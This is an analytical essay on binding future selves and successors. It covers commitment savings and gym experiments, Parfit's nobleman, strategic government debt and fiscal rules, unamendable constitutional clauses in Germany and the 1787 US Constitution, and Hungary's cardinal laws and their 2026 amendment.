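A penalty need not waste money if someone else can collect it and return it. *Optimal Illiquidity* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2025) models a government that requires people to save and shares out the penalties among everyone. The people in the model do not foresee their own bias. If all households are equally biased, a single account with an early-withdrawal penalty of 1 - β comes close to the best system. If some are more biased than others, a better approximation is two accounts, one with no restrictions and the other completely closed until retirement.

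Outside checks can also distinguish need from temptation. In *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, Halac and Yared found that when checking takes few enough resources, the best rule is a limit with an escape clause that lets a person who wants to exceed the limit ask for an audit.

### Whether people know what to guard against

Ashraf and colleagues tested the demand for commitment with a rural bank on the island of Mindanao. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients and randomly divided them into three groups. One group could open an account that paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account but locked deposits until the client reached a date or target amount they had chosen. A second group received the same visit and encouragement to save but no offer of the account, and a third received no visit. The bank allowed early withdrawal for a documented medical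 emergency, death in the family or move away, but nobody used these exceptions in the first six months.

Of the 710 clients who received the offer, 202 (28 per cent) accepted. After a year, average savings at the bank had risen 411 pesos more in the group assigned to the offer than in the group that received no visit. This was about 8 dollars, or roughly 80 per cent of the initial balance. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the difference from the group that received only encouragement could easily be due to chance. But clients assigned to the offer were about 6 percentage points more likely than those given only encouragement to have increased their savings at all, and the statistical evidence for that difference is stronger.

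When the lock expired on 110 accounts with a chosen date, the owners of 109 left the money in, though they were free to spend it. They may have approved of their earlier choice, but inertia could explain much of the result, since half of all the accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos.

Women whose survey answers showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to accept the offer, which is some evidence that people know their own weakness. Among men the difference was small and could have been due to chance. About 20 per cent of clients gave the opposite pattern of answers, patient now and impatient later, which Ashraf and colleagues judged to be mostly noise.

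In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) looked directly for noise of this kind in the demand for commitment. They offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between 80 dollars outright and 80 dollars only if they visited often enough over the next four weeks. No one who understands money and has perfect self-control should prefer the second. Yet 64 per cent chose it when it required 8 visits, 49 per cent when it required 12 and 32 per cent when it required 16. The researchers then offered the reverse, 80 dollars only if the member made fewer visits than the threshold. Between 27 and 34 per cent chose this contract, and about half of those who took a contract for more visits also took one for fewer.

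Few people can need protection from both too much exercise and too little. Carrera and colleagues conclude that many gym members had misjudged what the contracts were worth. Demand for the contracts fell when the researchers told some members about their past attendance and the general tendency to overestimate future attendance. They estimated that β, the weight people give to later benefits relative to immediate ones, averaged 0.55, while members believed theirs was 0.84. Under their model, those who signed up lost between about 8 and 19 dollars each on average, because many missed the target and forfeited the 80 dollars. The contracts increased attendance, but a plain subsidy for each visit would have achieved the same increase more efficiently.

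John reports a similar result from the Philippines in *When Commitment Fails*, a study of 913 people, some of whom could open a savings account with regular instalments and a penalty they set themselves. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of those who opened one defaulted and lost money. John suggests that they may have chosen penalties too small to change their behaviour.

Errors of this size do less damage when the commitment removes options. In the savings example, a person with a β of 0.55 who believes it is 0.84 will set the minimum at 44 when it should be 49. That leaves them about 0.3 per cent worse off than an even split, whereas full freedom would leave them 3.2 per cent worse off. A minimum that is too low still prevents the worst overspending, but a penalty that is too low prevents little, and the person also has to pay it.

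Other people make the opposite mistake and refuse a restriction that would help them. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 4,500 borrowers at six pawnshop branches in Mexico City. A borrower leaves gold, receives 70 per cent of its value, and has 90 days plus a short grace period to repay with interest. The usual contract has no payment schedule, and anyone who defaults loses the gold and whatever they have already paid. On randomly chosen days, a branch offered only this contract, only a contract with three monthly instalments and a small late fee, or a choice of the two.

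Compulsory instalments reduced borrowers' financial costs by 19 per cent and made default 7.7 percentage points less likely, but only 11 per cent of borrowers with a choice picked them. DiTraglia and colleagues compared borrowers given compulsory instalments, the usual contract, or a choice between the two, and estimated that instalments saved people who would have refused them an average of 192 pesos. Borrowers put their chance of recovering their gold at 92 per cent on average, but 54 per cent of those under the usual contract avoided default. The researchers suspect overconfidence, although their measures of overconfidence and present bias did not predict who chose instalments.

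Money doesn't fully measure welfare, since a borrower may value being able to delay. But DiTraglia and colleagues calculate that impatience alone could justify refusing the instalments only at discount rates above 1,000 per cent. The borrowers, as the current choosers, were too optimistic about their later selves. An outsider who restricted their choices served their own interest in keeping their money and gold better than most of them would have done themselves.

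### When the later self has different ideals

Temptation is easier to judge than a lasting change of values because the person disapproves of the choice both before and after making it. A dieter disapproves of eating cake at noon, wants it at dinner, and disapproves again the next morning. Someone whose values have changed for good doesn't later return to their earlier view.

Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will automatically give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard the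 man who asks as a corrupted later self. She promises. His ideals do fade, and he asks her to revoke the document.

The young man can argue that he is doing nothing unusual. If he already owned the estates, he could give them away now, and few people would say he had wronged the conservative he might have become. The document arranges the same gift for later. He can also say that he foresees his change of view and knows its likely cause, which is that rich landowners find reasons to keep their land. A change with that cause gives him no reason to doubt his present view.

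The older man can reply that he has learned something, and some of it may be fact. Suppose the gift has a 4 in 5 chance of helping the peasants, which the young man values at 10, and a 1 in 5 chance of harming them, perhaps because moneylenders will end up with the land, which he values at -10. He will know whether the gift would help or harm them by the time he inherits. An unbreakable promise to give the land away is worth 0.8 × 10 - 0.2 × 10 = 6. Leaving the choice open is worth 8 if he keeps his ideals, because he will cancel a harmful gift, and 0 if he loses them, because he will keep the land regardless. The young man should therefore bind himself only if he thinks he has more than a 1 in 4 chance of losing his ideals.

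Parfit's nobleman asks his wife never to consent, which prevents her from using her judgment as well as him from using his. He could instead ask her to consent only if she believes that the gift would harm the peasants. Suppose she judges this correctly four times in five. The arrangement is then worth 7.6 if his ideals last and 6 if they fade, so it is never worse than the unbreakable promise. It is better than leaving the choice open whenever the chance that his ideals will fade is above 1/16.

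This solution works for facts because both selves could agree on what would count as harm to the peasants. But the older man may say that twenty years of running an estate have changed his mind about what landowners owe. The young man can test part of that claim now by asking older landowners for their reasons and seeing whether they persuade him. If the insight comes only with experience, he cannot test it this way and has to decide how far to trust a judgment he does not yet understand.

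*L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, proposes that how much a later self's values should count depends on the kind of value at stake. Someone who loves water parks but will be bored by them in twenty years should not pay to join a twenty-year waiting list, because only the later self's enjoyment matters. Someone who supports a liberal immigration policy but expects to become illiberal, and who can decide today what the policy will be in twenty years, should choose the liberal one, because they regard their future view as mistaken. Commitments such as friendships fall in between, so the valuations of all one's selves count, and those held for longer count for more.

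The nobleman's case resembles the one about immigration, so on this proposal he may bind himself. But the same rule would entitle an equally confident conservative of twenty to prevent his older self from giving his estates away. Anyone who accepts the nobleman's binding but rejects the conservative's is relying on socialism being right about the land, not on a general right of younger selves over older ones. And if the older nobleman finds a way round the document, the rule supports him too, because his moral views are now the current ones.

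Parfit held that personal identity over time consists in psychological and physical connections, which can weaken by degrees. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he argued that past commitments bind a person less as those connections weaken. If the older man is in effect someone else, he cannot release the wife from a promise she made to the young man. But the young man then also has less authority over him, because people may not usually sign away what will belong to someone else. Beck, in *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), argues that living by Parfit's view might be far harder than Parfit allows. The wife's position illustrates the difficulty, since she is still married to the man whose request she must refuse.

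## Governments that borrow before losing office

A government that expects to lose an election has a fairly good idea of what its successor wants, whereas Parfit's nobleman could only guess how his views would change. The government usually cannot forbid its successor's plans, because a new majority can repeal old laws, but it can leave less money to pay for them. In a 2003 newspaper article quoted in OFCE's *Is public debt a right-wing or left-wing issue?* (2025), the economist Milton Friedman openly argued for this. He compared governments to spendthrift children, whose parents can restrain them only by cutting their allowance, and argued that tax cuts would lead to deficits that would hold down later spending.

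Borrowing before losing office works only if the next government honours the debt. Tabellini and Alesina (1988) point out in *Voting on the Budget Deficit* that today's voters cannot control what later majorities buy but can, in practice, make them repay what the state has borrowed. They suggest that a government refusing to repay would face fierce opposition from the citizens who hold its bonds.

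### A successor who wants to spend more

*Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models a conservative government that knows a higher-spending one will replace it. In the first of two periods, the conservatives set taxes and decide how much to borrow. In the second, their successor decides how much to spend and must raise enough tax to cover both that spending and the debt. The economic harm from taxes grows faster than the taxes themselves. A successor that inherits debt already has to tax heavily to repay it, so taxing more to fund further spending does more harm, and the successor spends less than it otherwise would.

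In a simple numerical version, each government wants to minimise

(tax this year)² + (tax next year)² + w × (next year's spending - target)².

The weight w measures how much a government cares about the level of spending compared with the harm from taxes. The conservatives have a target of 40 and a weight of 3, and their successor has a target of 100 and a weight of 1. Spending this year is fixed at 30. If the conservatives were staying in office, they would spend 30 again next year and borrow nothing. The table shows what happens when they have to hand over power, judged by the conservatives' standards.

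| | Balanced budget | Deficit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax this year | 30 | 20 |
| Successor's spending | 50 | 45 |
| Tax next year | 50 | 55 |
| Harm from taxes | 3,400 | 3,425 |
| Harm from missing the spending target | 300 | 75 |
| Total harm | 3,700 | 3,500 |

The conservatives do best with a deficit of 10. Spending then ends up between the 30 they would have chosen and the 50 their successor would have chosen without the debt, as in Persson and Svensson's general result. But the total harm would be only 2,100 if the conservatives could fix next year's spending at 30 themselves. With a balanced budget, leaving the choice to the successor therefore has an option value of -1,600, and running the deficit reduces the harm by only an eighth of that amount.

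Disagreement about spending is not enough to produce a deficit. The conservatives expect taxes to rise from 30 to 50. If the successor were sure to spend 50 whatever it inherited, they could reduce the total harm from taxes by collecting more now and leaving a surplus. They borrow only if restraining the successor's spending matters more to them than evening out taxes. Persson and Svensson's condition is that the conservatives are more "stubborn" than their successor, which in this example means having a higher w. A government with a target of 60 and a weight of 1 would also spend 30 if it stayed in office, but it would balance the budget before handing over to the same successor because its reasons to borrow and to save would cancel out.

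A high-spending government that expects a low-spending successor has the opposite strategic motive, because leaving a surplus can encourage the successor to spend more. But it also expects taxes to fall, which gives it a reason to postpone them, so it will leave a surplus only if it is the more stubborn of the two. If the weights are fixed, as they are here, one party cannot run deficits while the other runs surpluses, since each would have to be more stubborn than its rival.

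### Parties that want to buy different things

Alesina and Tabellini (1987) assumed that the two parties disagree about what the government should buy, and found that both borrow too much. Their working paper, *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy*, became an article in 1990.

Suppose one party cares only about schools and the other only about roads. The state has 100 to spend in each of two years. It can borrow without interest but must repay everything by the end of the second year. Spending g on a party's favoured service is worth √g to that party, and spending on the other service is worth nothing. If the party in office has a chance P of winning the next election, borrowing b gives it

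√(100 + b) + P√(100 - b).

At P = 1/2, the party in office does best by borrowing 60, so it spends 160 this year and leaves 40 for next year. This is worth 15.8 to it, compared with 15 for a balanced budget, because half the time the cuts that repay the debt will fall on a service it doesn't want. A party certain of re-election would borrow nothing, while one with a 90 per cent chance would borrow about 10.

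If each party cares somewhat about both services, a party about to lose office may do better to leave a surplus, because its successor might respond to a debt by cutting mainly the service the outgoing party values. Alesina and Tabellini found that borrowing becomes more likely again when the successor has to provide a minimum of each service. Once the outgoing party's favoured service is at the minimum, the successor has to make any further cuts to its own.

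### Evidence from elections

Alesina and Tabellini's model predicts that left-wing governments that expect to lose office will borrow more, like any other government in that position. Persson and Svensson's model, as it is usually read, predicts that they will borrow less, so that their right-wing successors have more to spend.

Pettersson-Lidbom (2001), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, tested these predictions using data from 277 Swedish municipalities for 1974 to 1994. The municipalities were free to borrow and held elections on the same day every three years. Excluding councils where neither bloc had a majority left 1,628 observations.

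Nobody had recorded how likely each government thought it was to lose. Pettersson-Lidbom first used whether it actually lost, but this is a noisy measure of expectations, and the debt itself might have influenced voters. He therefore predicted each government's chance of defeat from how often power had changed hands in its municipality over the whole period. Power never changed hands in 117 municipalities and changed hands at least three times in 90.

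By this measure, a right-wing government certain of defeat left 1,654 kronor more debt per resident than one certain of staying, or about 15 per cent of the average debt. A left-wing government certain of defeat left 1,279 kronor less, or about 11 per cent. With actual election results in place of this measure, the right's figure falls to 577 kronor, while the left's hardly changes.

The estimates could be misleading if municipalities where power often changes hands differ in other lasting ways that affect borrowing. Pettersson-Lidbom found no statistical sign of this. In a separate analysis, he compared each municipality only with itself over time. In election years, debt rose by 12 per cent under right-wing governments that went on to lose and by 6 per cent under those that won. Under left-wing governments, it rose by 1.5 per cent before a defeat and 7.2 per cent before a win.

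Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. Goeminne and Smolders (2009), in *Strategic use of debt in Flemish municipalities*, examined 294 municipalities over four elections and found the pattern Persson and Svensson predicted, but only among left-wing governments. They also cite earlier support from British national data and from western Europe, as well as several comparisons of rich countries that found no effect. One of these comparisons, by Robert Franzese, found tentative signs of the reverse of the Swedish pattern. Countries differ in so many ways that such comparisons could easily miss an effect of the size found in Sweden, but the comparisons also give no reason to think the effect is universal.

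A defeated president who is still in office knows who will govern next. *Strategic debt and unified governments* (2020) uses this fact to study monthly budgets in Latin American democracies from 1980 to 2005. It reports that surprise defeats led to larger deficits during the transition, but only where the president's side controlled the legislature. This is good evidence that defeat changes borrowing when a government is free to act on it. It is weaker evidence that presidents borrow to restrain their successors, because they may instead be rewarding supporters before leaving.

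A left-wing successor may not spend freely. López-Villavicencio (2025) finds that newly elected left-wing governments in the European Union tend to be fiscally conservative, while right-wing ones mostly keep existing policy. In *Public Debt Levels and Real Interest Rates*, Ehrlich, Kay and Thapar (2025) compared parliamentary elections in which one party barely won a majority with elections in which no party won one. Elections without a majority winner raised debt by 17 percentage points of national income. This comparison concerns divided power after an election, so it cannot show whether governments borrow because they expect to lose.

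### What both sides lose

In the example of schools and roads, the party in office gains about 0.8 by borrowing 60. The party out of office loses about 1.8, because it will have only 40 to spend if it wins. Before either party knows which will govern first, each can expect 10 from a balanced budget and 9.5 from unrestricted borrowing. If they take turns governing first over two rounds, each ends up with about 19 instead of 20, because it loses more when its rival borrows than it gains from its own borrowing.

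Tabellini and Alesina proved a more general version of this. Voters who do not yet know who will be in the majority unanimously prefer a balanced budget, but once they know, the majority may prefer to borrow. Each majority would like a balanced-budget rule to bind every majority except itself. A rule that a simple majority can repeal will therefore not last, and one that requires a larger majority to repeal may prevent the state from responding to an emergency.

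The same symmetry makes it hard for an outgoing government to justify limiting its successor's choices. It may believe, perhaps correctly, that its rivals will spend badly, but they believe the same about it, and the voters have just been asked to choose between them. If every government were allowed to act on its low opinion of the next, both sides would end up with the 9.5.

Cunha and Ornelas (2017) argue that good policy requires limits on either political turnover or public debt, but not both. Less turnover would reduce the incentive to borrow, since a party that expects to stay in office also expects to deal with the debt. But it would also make it harder for voters to remove a bad government, which is a strong reason to limit debt instead.

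### How strict a limit should be

Suppose the first year has a 1 in 5 chance of an emergency that would double the value of that year's spending to whichever party is in office. Both parties would agree in advance to borrow 60 in an emergency and nothing otherwise. But a government with an even chance of defeat wants to borrow 60 even in an ordinary year, so outsiders cannot tell from the request alone whether there is an emergency. In an emergency, the same government would want to borrow 88.

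| Rule | Value to each party, before it knows who governs first |
|---|---|
| No limit | 10.68 |
| Balanced budget in all cases | 11.00 |
| Debt ceiling of 18 | 11.05 |
| Balanced budget, but up to 60 in a verified emergency | 11.16 |

The ceiling of 18 is only slightly better than a balanced budget, because governments borrow up to it whether or not there is an emergency. With these numbers, having no limit is better than requiring a balanced budget only if emergencies happen more than 54 per cent of the time. The last row assumes that someone can verify the emergency reliably and at no cost.

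*Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) studies this trade-off over many periods. The government in the model gives too much weight to present spending, and only it can observe how much spending is needed. The bias can be read as a politician discounting the future by the chance of no longer being in power. The problem is then almost the same as that of the person who sets a minimum level of saving. If needs in one year reveal nothing about needs in the next, a simple debt limit is best under fairly general conditions.

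Needs usually persist, however, and Halac and Yared show that the best rule then loosens after a government has spent heavily. This deters governments from exaggerating their needs, although it may seem to reward overspending. A government with low needs today will probably have low needs tomorrow, and loose limits do the most harm when needs are low. It therefore has more to lose by claiming an emergency than a government facing a real one. But a long run of real emergencies can push the debt to its maximum. The rule is also hard to keep, because once tomorrow comes, everyone would prefer to tighten the limit again.

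Governments comply with their fiscal rules only about half the time, according to an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate cited in Yared's *Rising Government Debt* (2019). Switzerland is one of the more encouraging cases. Its debt fell from 29 per cent of national income in 2003, when it adopted a rule, to 20 per cent in 2016. A legislative supermajority can suspend the rule in a natural disaster or severe recession. Yared reports that such escape clauses are worth having if shocks vary widely and governments are strongly biased, provided that the clauses, like the audits for personal savings, do not take too many resources to use. More than 120 countries now have fiscal rules, according to the IMF's *Fiscal rules foster stability as spending pressures grow* (2025). The early rules were too rigid in downturns, and governments later made them more flexible.

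A rule can survive for a time even if no court or outside body enforces it. In Halac and Yared (2025), *A Theory of Fiscal Responsibility and Irresponsibility*, each government wants to overspend now but wants later governments to be careful. It follows the rule because breaking it would set a precedent for later governments. In a severe enough crisis, it breaks the rule anyway, and overspending continues until another crisis restores restraint. A stronger bias toward overspending can make restraint easier to sustain, because governments have more to fear from a successor that feels free to overspend.

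Restricting a successor can also make borrowing cheaper for the present government, because lenders charge more if they expect the next government to borrow heavily and perhaps default. Arce and Villa (2026), in *Sovereign Risk with Endogenous Debt Limits*, model a government that announces a debt ceiling for its successor, which the successor can exceed if it accepts some political damage. The ceiling lowers interest rates at once, because lenders expect the successor to borrow less. In the paper's data, emerging economies with fiscal rules pay about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points less to borrow than similar countries without them, although countries that adopt rules may also be more careful in other ways. A completely rigid ceiling can raise rates instead, because a government that cannot borrow in a crisis may default.

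## Constitutional clauses that later majorities cannot change

Debt leaves a successor's legal powers intact and only reduces the money for using them. A constitution can go further and remove an option by law. Most constitutions allow a large enough majority to restore the option, but a few have ruled out any amendment on certain subjects.

### Germany's clause and what it covers

Amending the Basic Law, Germany's constitution since 1949, requires two-thirds of the Bundestag and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. Article 79(3) rules out some amendments whatever the majority. Parliament may not abolish the division of the country into states or the states' share in making federal law. It also may not change the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity and binds the state to basic rights. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic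 and social federal state, in which all public authority comes from the people and the law binds every branch of government. Parliament can amend the other basic rights, in Articles 2 to 19, as long as it preserves those principles.

Germany's Weimar constitution of 1919 allowed two-thirds of the deputies present to amend it, and most lawyers of the time saw no limit on what they could change. On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag used this procedure to pass the Enabling Act, by 444 votes to 94, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws alone, even laws that departed from the constitution. The police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and Nazi stormtroopers stood in the hall. Members of the Parliamentary Council, which drafted West Germany's Basic Law in 1948 and 1949, had seen this happen and argued that a constitution should not give an anti-democratic movement apparently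 legal means to destroy it.

The Federal Constitutional Court has read the clause narrowly. A 1968 amendment let the authorities tap telephones without ever telling the person tapped, and replaced court review with review by a body that parliament appointed. In 1970 the court upheld the amendment by five votes to three, reasoning that the clause prevents the abolition of the constitutional order but leaves parliament free to modify even basic principles for good reasons. The dissenters thought the clause should also guard against gradual decay. In 2004 the court upheld an amendment that permitted bugging in private homes, but struck down much of the statute implementing it. In 2009 it approved the European Union's Lisbon Treaty, but held that parliament could not dissolve Germany into a European federal state. Only the German people could do that, by adopting a new constitution.

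A narrow reading of an unamendable clause leaves later parliaments free to depart from the drafters' views in nearly every case where they might have good reasons to. It also allows changes that do damage only in combination.

Even a strict reading would not have prevented everything that happened in 1933. A month before the Enabling Act, an emergency decree had suspended freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and personal liberty without amending the constitution. A government willing to arrest deputies can also ignore a court. Article 79(3) does not apply to ordinary laws, either. Until December 2024, a simple majority could have changed the number of constitutional judges or the length of their terms. Parliament then wrote both into the Basic Law, with Hungary and Poland in mind, but the rule that a judge needs a two-thirds vote to be elected stayed in an ordinary statute.

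### A clause that protected the slave trade

At the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, delegates from the far South warned that their states would not join a union that could stop them importing enslaved Africans. The convention agreed that Congress could not ban the trade before 1808, but an amendment approved by ten of the thirteen states could still have overturned the bargain. John Rutledge of South Carolina said he could never agree to let these terms be altered by states that had no stake in slavery and were prejudiced against it. The delegates therefore added a proviso to Article V, which governs amendments. It barred any amendment before 1808 from affecting the clause on the slave trade or a related one on direct taxes, which kept Congress from placing a special head tax on slaves.

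Rutledge correctly predicted what his successors would do. Congress passed a ban in March 1807, and it took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. South Carolina had reopened its own trade at the end of 1803, and over the next four years ships landed tens of thousands of captives there. Congress might not have acted sooner if it had been free to, but the two provisions barred it from doing so.

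In 1861 Congress proposed the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred any amendment giving Congress power over slavery within the states. A handful of states ratified it before the Civil War made it moot.

### When the drafters are the worse party

Rutledge and the Germans who wrote Article 79(3) both trusted their own values, expected a later majority to reject them, and removed that majority's power to act. Drafters' confidence therefore doesn't show whether a clause is good, and neither does an accurate forecast, since Rutledge's was accurate. People in every period tend to trust their own values and distrust their successors'. If that were enough reason to bind successors, it would justify both clauses.

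It helps to ask what happens if the drafters are wrong. Consider only the cases in which a later majority is large enough to amend the constitution and wants to make the forbidden change. Let p be the chance that the drafters had the better view, B the benefit of stopping a bad change, and H the harm of stopping a good one. The clause is worth

pB - (1 - p)H,

which is positive when p is greater than H/(B + H).

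Suppose a clause forbids abolishing elections. If it wrongly blocks abolition, people keep a system that serves them less well than another would, but they can still pursue most of their aims through it. If elections are abolished and that proves a mistake, people may have no lawful way to restore them. If the harm of wrongly blocking the change (H) is 10 and the harm of wrongly allowing it (B) is 100, the clause is worth having as long as the drafters have more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. With the clause protecting the slave trade, wrongly blocking change did the greater harm. It meant lifelong slavery for the people on the ships and for their children, while wrongly ending the trade would have denied planters some labour until a later Congress reopened it. With H at 100 and B at 10, the drafters would need to be more than 91 per cent sure they were right.

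These figures are invented, and the drafters would supply the real ones. Rutledge would not have counted the harm to the captives. The calculation works only if the drafters count everyone the clause affects, and deciding whom to count is a moral judgment that a later generation may make better. Still, anyone who wants to bind successors can check whether the people who would bear the harm had a say, which the captives did not have in 1787.

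The German clause fails at least one of these tests. It protects the means by which people correct mistakes, but it also protects the country's division into states, which is more a matter of preference, since a country can be well governed without federalism.

### Jefferson, Madison and the rights of the dead

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to bind the next, however good its values. Writing to James Madison from Paris in September 1789, he argued that the earth belongs to the living and that the dead have no powers or rights over it. He calculated from French mortality tables that more than half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead within about nineteen years. By then the majority that had made a law or constitution would no longer exist, so he thought it should lapse. He considered a power of repeal inadequate because factions, bribery and unequal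 representation could keep a law in force long after most people had turned against it.

Madison replied the following February. He feared that a constitution with an expiry date would never gain the habitual respect that even a good government needs, and that each expiry would set off a dangerous struggle. He expected property to lose value as the date approached, because nobody would know which laws would survive. Some acts of the dead also benefit the living, he argued, so the living can fairly be asked to help pay for them. He thought that people who could change a law but leave it alone have tacitly consented to it. If silence could never count as consent, he added, even majority rule would have no authority over people who had not expressly agreed to it.

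That last argument works much better for an ordinary constitution than for an unamendable clause. If people cannot change a rule, their silence may show only that they see no point in objecting. Article 146 at least lets Germans replace the whole Basic Law with a new constitution that they freely adopt, although lawyers disagree about whether the principles in Article 79(3) would also limit the new constitution.

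Jefferson's rule has the opposite weakness. It would have ended the protection of the slave trade in 1807, a year or less before it ended anyway, and the protection of German democracy in 1968, when the two largest parties governed together with far more than two-thirds of the seats. That coalition did not want to abolish elections, but the rule would have removed the protection even if it had.

### Hungary's two-thirds laws

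Since the end of communism, Hungarian governments have needed two-thirds of the deputies present to pass or change laws on certain subjects, such as elections and the courts. Dunay explains that the system's designers assumed no party would hold that many seats alone, so the main parties would have to compromise. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won that many. Beáta Bakó writes in Verfassungsblog's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (2026) that Fidesz renamed these "cardinal laws" and extended them to pensions, migration and some taxes, expecting that a later government with an ordinary majority could not change its policies. In *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power*, Gizińska (2026) puts the number of subjects covered at about 35.

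The arrangement did not constrain Fidesz, which had enough votes to amend a cardinal law on its own. Fidesz also gave its appointees long terms in posts from which they could block later governments. For example, Parliament could not adopt a budget without the approval of a three-member Fiscal Council, and if it had no budget by the end of March, the president could dissolve it. *Hungary's Illiberal Turn* identified this combination of cardinal laws and long appointments within two years of the 2010 election. In 2011 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that the more policy a two-thirds majority fixed in cardinal laws, the less later elections would matter.

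Fidesz lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, points out that the same share of the vote had given Fidesz 67.8 per cent of the seats in 2022. Fidesz had rewritten the electoral law to favour the largest party, and had not foreseen that another party might become the largest. Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats, eight more than it needed for a two-thirds majority. With 100 to 132 seats, it could have formed a government but would have needed votes from other parties to change a cardinal law.

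On 13 July Hungary's parliament passed the seventeenth amendment to the constitution by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz stayed away. The amendment reduced the scope of the cardinal laws, which require a two-thirds majority to change. The government said these laws needlessly restricted any smaller democratic majority, as quoted in Molnár's *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (2026). Simple majorities can now decide on taxes, pensions, state assets and farmland, but elections and the Constitutional Court are among the subjects that still require two-thirds. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) welcomed the change for day-to-day policy but questioned it for bodies that check the government, such as the audit office and the authority for information rights. According to CMS's *Hungary's parliament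 passes amendment of the constitution* (2026), the final text still loosened the rules for both bodies. It also abolished the Fiscal Council's veto.

Tisza could have written its own tax policy into a cardinal law, but it left a future Fidesz government able to reverse that policy by a simple majority. Other parts of the same amendment look more like Fidesz's methods. Parliament ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had elected in 2024, and barred anyone who has served twelve years as a deputy from standing again. Gizińska reports that the limit excludes 22 of the 52 current Fidesz deputies. Sulyok signed the amendment on 18 July but warned that it set a damaging precedent. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, accept that his removal could be justified, but object that the government gave the public only five days to comment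 and offered almost no reasons.

In August the Constitutional Court rejected challenges to the amendment. Hungary has no equivalent of Article 79(3), and in 2013 Fidesz had limited the court to checking whether parliament followed the correct procedure. Tímea Drinóczi observes in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026) that this restriction, which Fidesz wrote to protect its own amendments, now protects amendments made by its opponents.

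The cardinal laws therefore gave Fidesz little protection against the successor it had most reason to fear. They would have constrained a narrow winner, which would have had a weaker mandate and probably more moderate plans, but they failed against a party that won by a landslide.

### People unsure of their own future values

The case for binding successors assumes that the current chooser's values are settled, but some social contract theorists assume the opposite. James Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan argued in 1985 that people who do not know their future position can agree on fair general rules out of self-interest. This agreement weakens once people learn their position, as the voters' agreement on a balanced budget does. A more recent argument avoids this problem by starting from people who know their position but not what they will care about in twenty years, since that uncertainty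 lasts much longer.

The argument applies Kreps's reasoning about menus to institutions. Suppose a citizen prefers policy A to policy B today, but sees a 20 per cent chance of coming to prefer B. Being stuck with the wrong policy would mean a loss of 50, so the expected loss is 10 if A is fixed permanently and 40 if B is. If rules that keep both policies available involve a loss of only 5, through delay or extra administration, the citizen should prefer those rules. A neighbour with the opposite preference and the same doubts should prefer them too, so the two can agree on rules while still disagreeing about policy. The agreement fails if either of them sees less than a 10 per cent chance of changing their mind.

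In a dispute over new housing, for instance, someone who wants to preserve a neighbourhood may later want their children to be able to afford a home there, and someone who wants to build may come to value quiet. Both could accept permission to build in a few areas for a limited time, followed by a review. The buildings would stay, but permission to build more could lapse.

On this view, a future deserves protection only if the person can make sense of it under values they already hold and has some practicable way of reaching it. The drafters of Article 79(3) would have said that a fascist future did not meet this condition, so they had no obligation to protect it. But the slave trade clause fails by its supporters' own standards, because Americans who had just fought a war in the name of liberty could easily understand abolition as an application of liberty. George Mason of Virginia, himself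 a slaveholder, denounced the trade at the convention.

The argument favours protecting the means of changing course, such as elections and free inquiry, over protecting particular policies. A power to abolish elections adds one option today but removes many later ones. People who want to keep their options open therefore have a reason to rule out that power, but not to make a pension formula permanent.

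Its weakness is that it counts only the people who make the agreement. That leaves out enslaved Africans, who were not parties to the bargain of 1787, and people not yet born, who cannot be parties to any agreement. Older citizens also gain less from flexibility than younger ones, because they expect to change their minds less often. And someone who is certain of their values, or pretends to be, can hold out for terms that suit them while less certain people make the concessions.

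### Delay, supermajorities and repeated votes

A constitution can make a clause harder to change than an ordinary law without making it unamendable. It can require parliament to wait before a final vote, find a larger majority, or pass the same text again after an election. Sweden requires a second vote after an election for constitutional changes, with a simple majority each time. Denmark also requires two parliaments to agree, and then a referendum.

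| Later majority that wants the change | One-year delay | Two-thirds vote | Two votes with an election between | No amendment allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters frightened by a passing crisis | Stops it | May not stop it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A narrow majority that lasts one term | Does not | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| A single landslide | Does not | Does not | Stops it | Stops it |
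| A party that wins one landslide after another | Does not | Does not | Only postpones it | Stops it while courts are obeyed |
| Broad agreement that lasts for decades | Does not | Does not | Only postpones it | Stops it |

A two-thirds rule can block even a dominant party for a while. Fidesz fell just below two-thirds after by-election defeats in 2015, and in November 2016 its amendment to write "constitutional identity" into Hungary's constitution failed by two votes. Fidesz regained its majority in 2018 and passed a similar amendment within months.

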